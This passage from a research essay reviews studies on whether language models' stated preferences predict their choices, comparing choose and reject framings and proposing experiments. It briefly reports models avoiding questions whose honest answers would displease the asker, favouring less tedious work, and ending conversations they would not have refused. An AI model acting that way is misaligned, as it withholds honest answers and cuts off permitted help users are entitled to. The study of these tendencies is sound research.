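A model's choice between two tasks is closer to ordinary behaviour when the model then has to do the task it picked. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models such choices. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking.

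Forced choice still had problems when the models had to do the task they chose. When they chose between questions to answer, six of the 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they picked it at least 76 percent of the time when the options were equally attractive. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, but the correlation weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 without those six. For choices between occupational tasks, the trend was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the most biased models. Anyone who uses behaviour to check a questionnaire therefore has to balance the order of the options in both.

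Wang and colleagues didn't compare these choices with a hypothetical ranking of the same tasks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to this comparison. Models rated their motivation for each task in separate sessions, then chose between two tasks and carried one out. When a model picked the same task both times it faced a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings didn't differ significantly. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) also reports correlations between models' stated preferences and their choices while moving around a virtual environment.

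Taken with the writing competitions, these results suggest that elicited preferences are better at predicting what a model picks than how well it works.

### When the measure of behaviour depends on the prompt

Some studies treat answers about concrete scenarios as behaviour. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions about principles and compared the answers with the models' choices in specific situations. The share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

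Not all of those differences are contradictions. One general question was whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model played a man named Peter and said which of two women it liked. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the richer woman. Wang and colleagues also object that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the models never had to act on their choices.

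The answer options can change how well a model's stated preferences appear to match its choices. *Mind the Gap* compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in moral dilemmas. When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the abstract questions also allowed neutral answers, which the ranking excluded, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, many models gave so few decisive answers that their correlations fell to around zero or below.

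The same problem appears when researchers infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had an illness, and separately asked them to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers, they worked out how heavily each model seemed to weigh a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. They also asked the models to state those weights directly.

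| Model | Decisions that fit the stated costs | Decisions that fit the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The costs stated by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted the decisions worse than choosing among the three options at random, which would match a third of them on average. The inferred costs did better partly because they were fitted to the decisions. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which makes their decisions easy to match.

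More importantly for the "more" and "less" frames, the inferred costs changed when Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. The models then deferred less, as though deferring had become more costly. Decisions can therefore be as sensitive to a prompt's wording as questionnaire answers are.

### Using behaviour to choose between the frames

If the choose frame ranks a food bank above a museum and the reject frame ranks the museum higher, a researcher can test the model's behaviour on two tasks. The first is a selection task, in which the model recommends one of them to a new donor. The second is an exclusion task, in which the model advises a donor who already gives to both and has to cancel one donation.

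None of these studies made that comparison, because none fitted a separate scale to reject-frame answers. They also mostly measured selection, in which a model recommends a charity, divides a gift or picks a task. Refusals come closer to exclusion, but a model that refuses to compare two charities hasn't turned down either one in particular.

The high correlations between choose-frame and reject-frame preferences also don't show how well the reject-frame preferences predict behaviour. Suppose the choose scale correlates at 0.95 with donation advice and at 0.90 with the reject scale (after flipping the reject scale's sign). The reject scale's correlation with the advice could then be between 0.72 and 0.99, so it might predict the advice much worse or slightly better than the choose scale does.

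The informative pairs are those that the two scales put in opposite orders, because on each one the researcher can check which scale predicts the model's behaviour. If the scales follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.90, they will disagree on about 14 percent of pairs, or roughly 370 of the 2,556 pairs that Slama and colleagues used.

| Better predictor of selection | Better predictor of exclusion | Likely interpretation |
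|---|---|---|
| Choose scale | Choose scale | The choose frame is the better guide to behaviour |
| Reject scale | Reject scale | The reject frame is the better guide to behaviour |
| Choose scale | Reject scale | The model's ordering depends on what it has to do |
| Neither beats chance | Neither beats chance | Neither scale guides behaviour on the disputed pairs |

One scale can also predict behaviour less well than the other simply because its answers are noisier. The researcher should collect enough answers to make both scales about equally reliable before comparing them.

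The task choices of Wang and colleagues would be easy to adapt. The model would choose one of two tasks and do it in one condition, and reject one and do the other in the second condition. The practical result is the same, since the model does one of the two tasks either way, and the conditions differ only in whether it chooses or rejects.

However, both conditions require the model to name an option, so prominence could affect those choices too. The reject scale could then predict the dropped tasks even if the model had no aversion to them.

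Some of the acts should therefore not involve naming one option. One user could ask the model to divide $100,000 in new funding among all 36 recipients, and another could ask it to divide $100,000 in cuts. The amounts would show how the model treats each recipient. Prominence might still affect the amounts, but the model could not answer just by naming a prominent recipient.

Leaving a conversation is another behaviour that elicited preferences might predict. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Fish and Sleight (2025) gave models a way to end conversations, and many used it. In many cases, a model left a conversation even though it would not have refused the request. A reject scale might therefore predict which conversations a model leaves without predicting which requests it refuses, so researchers should test the two separately.

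If each scale does predict its own kind of act, it remains to be found out whether the model weighs good and bad features differently, and asking the model may not help much. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four features. A simple formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4 percent of new ones, but the feature a model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61 percent of the time.

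Fitting the same kind of formula separately to acts of selection and acts of exclusion would show whether the weights change. To test Shafir's theory, the formula would also need a separate weight for each step between a feature's levels. Freedman and Toni gave each feature a single weight, so a drop in safety from high to medium counts as much as a drop from medium to low. If bad features matter more when a model rejects, the drop from medium to low should gain weight relative to the drop from high to medium.
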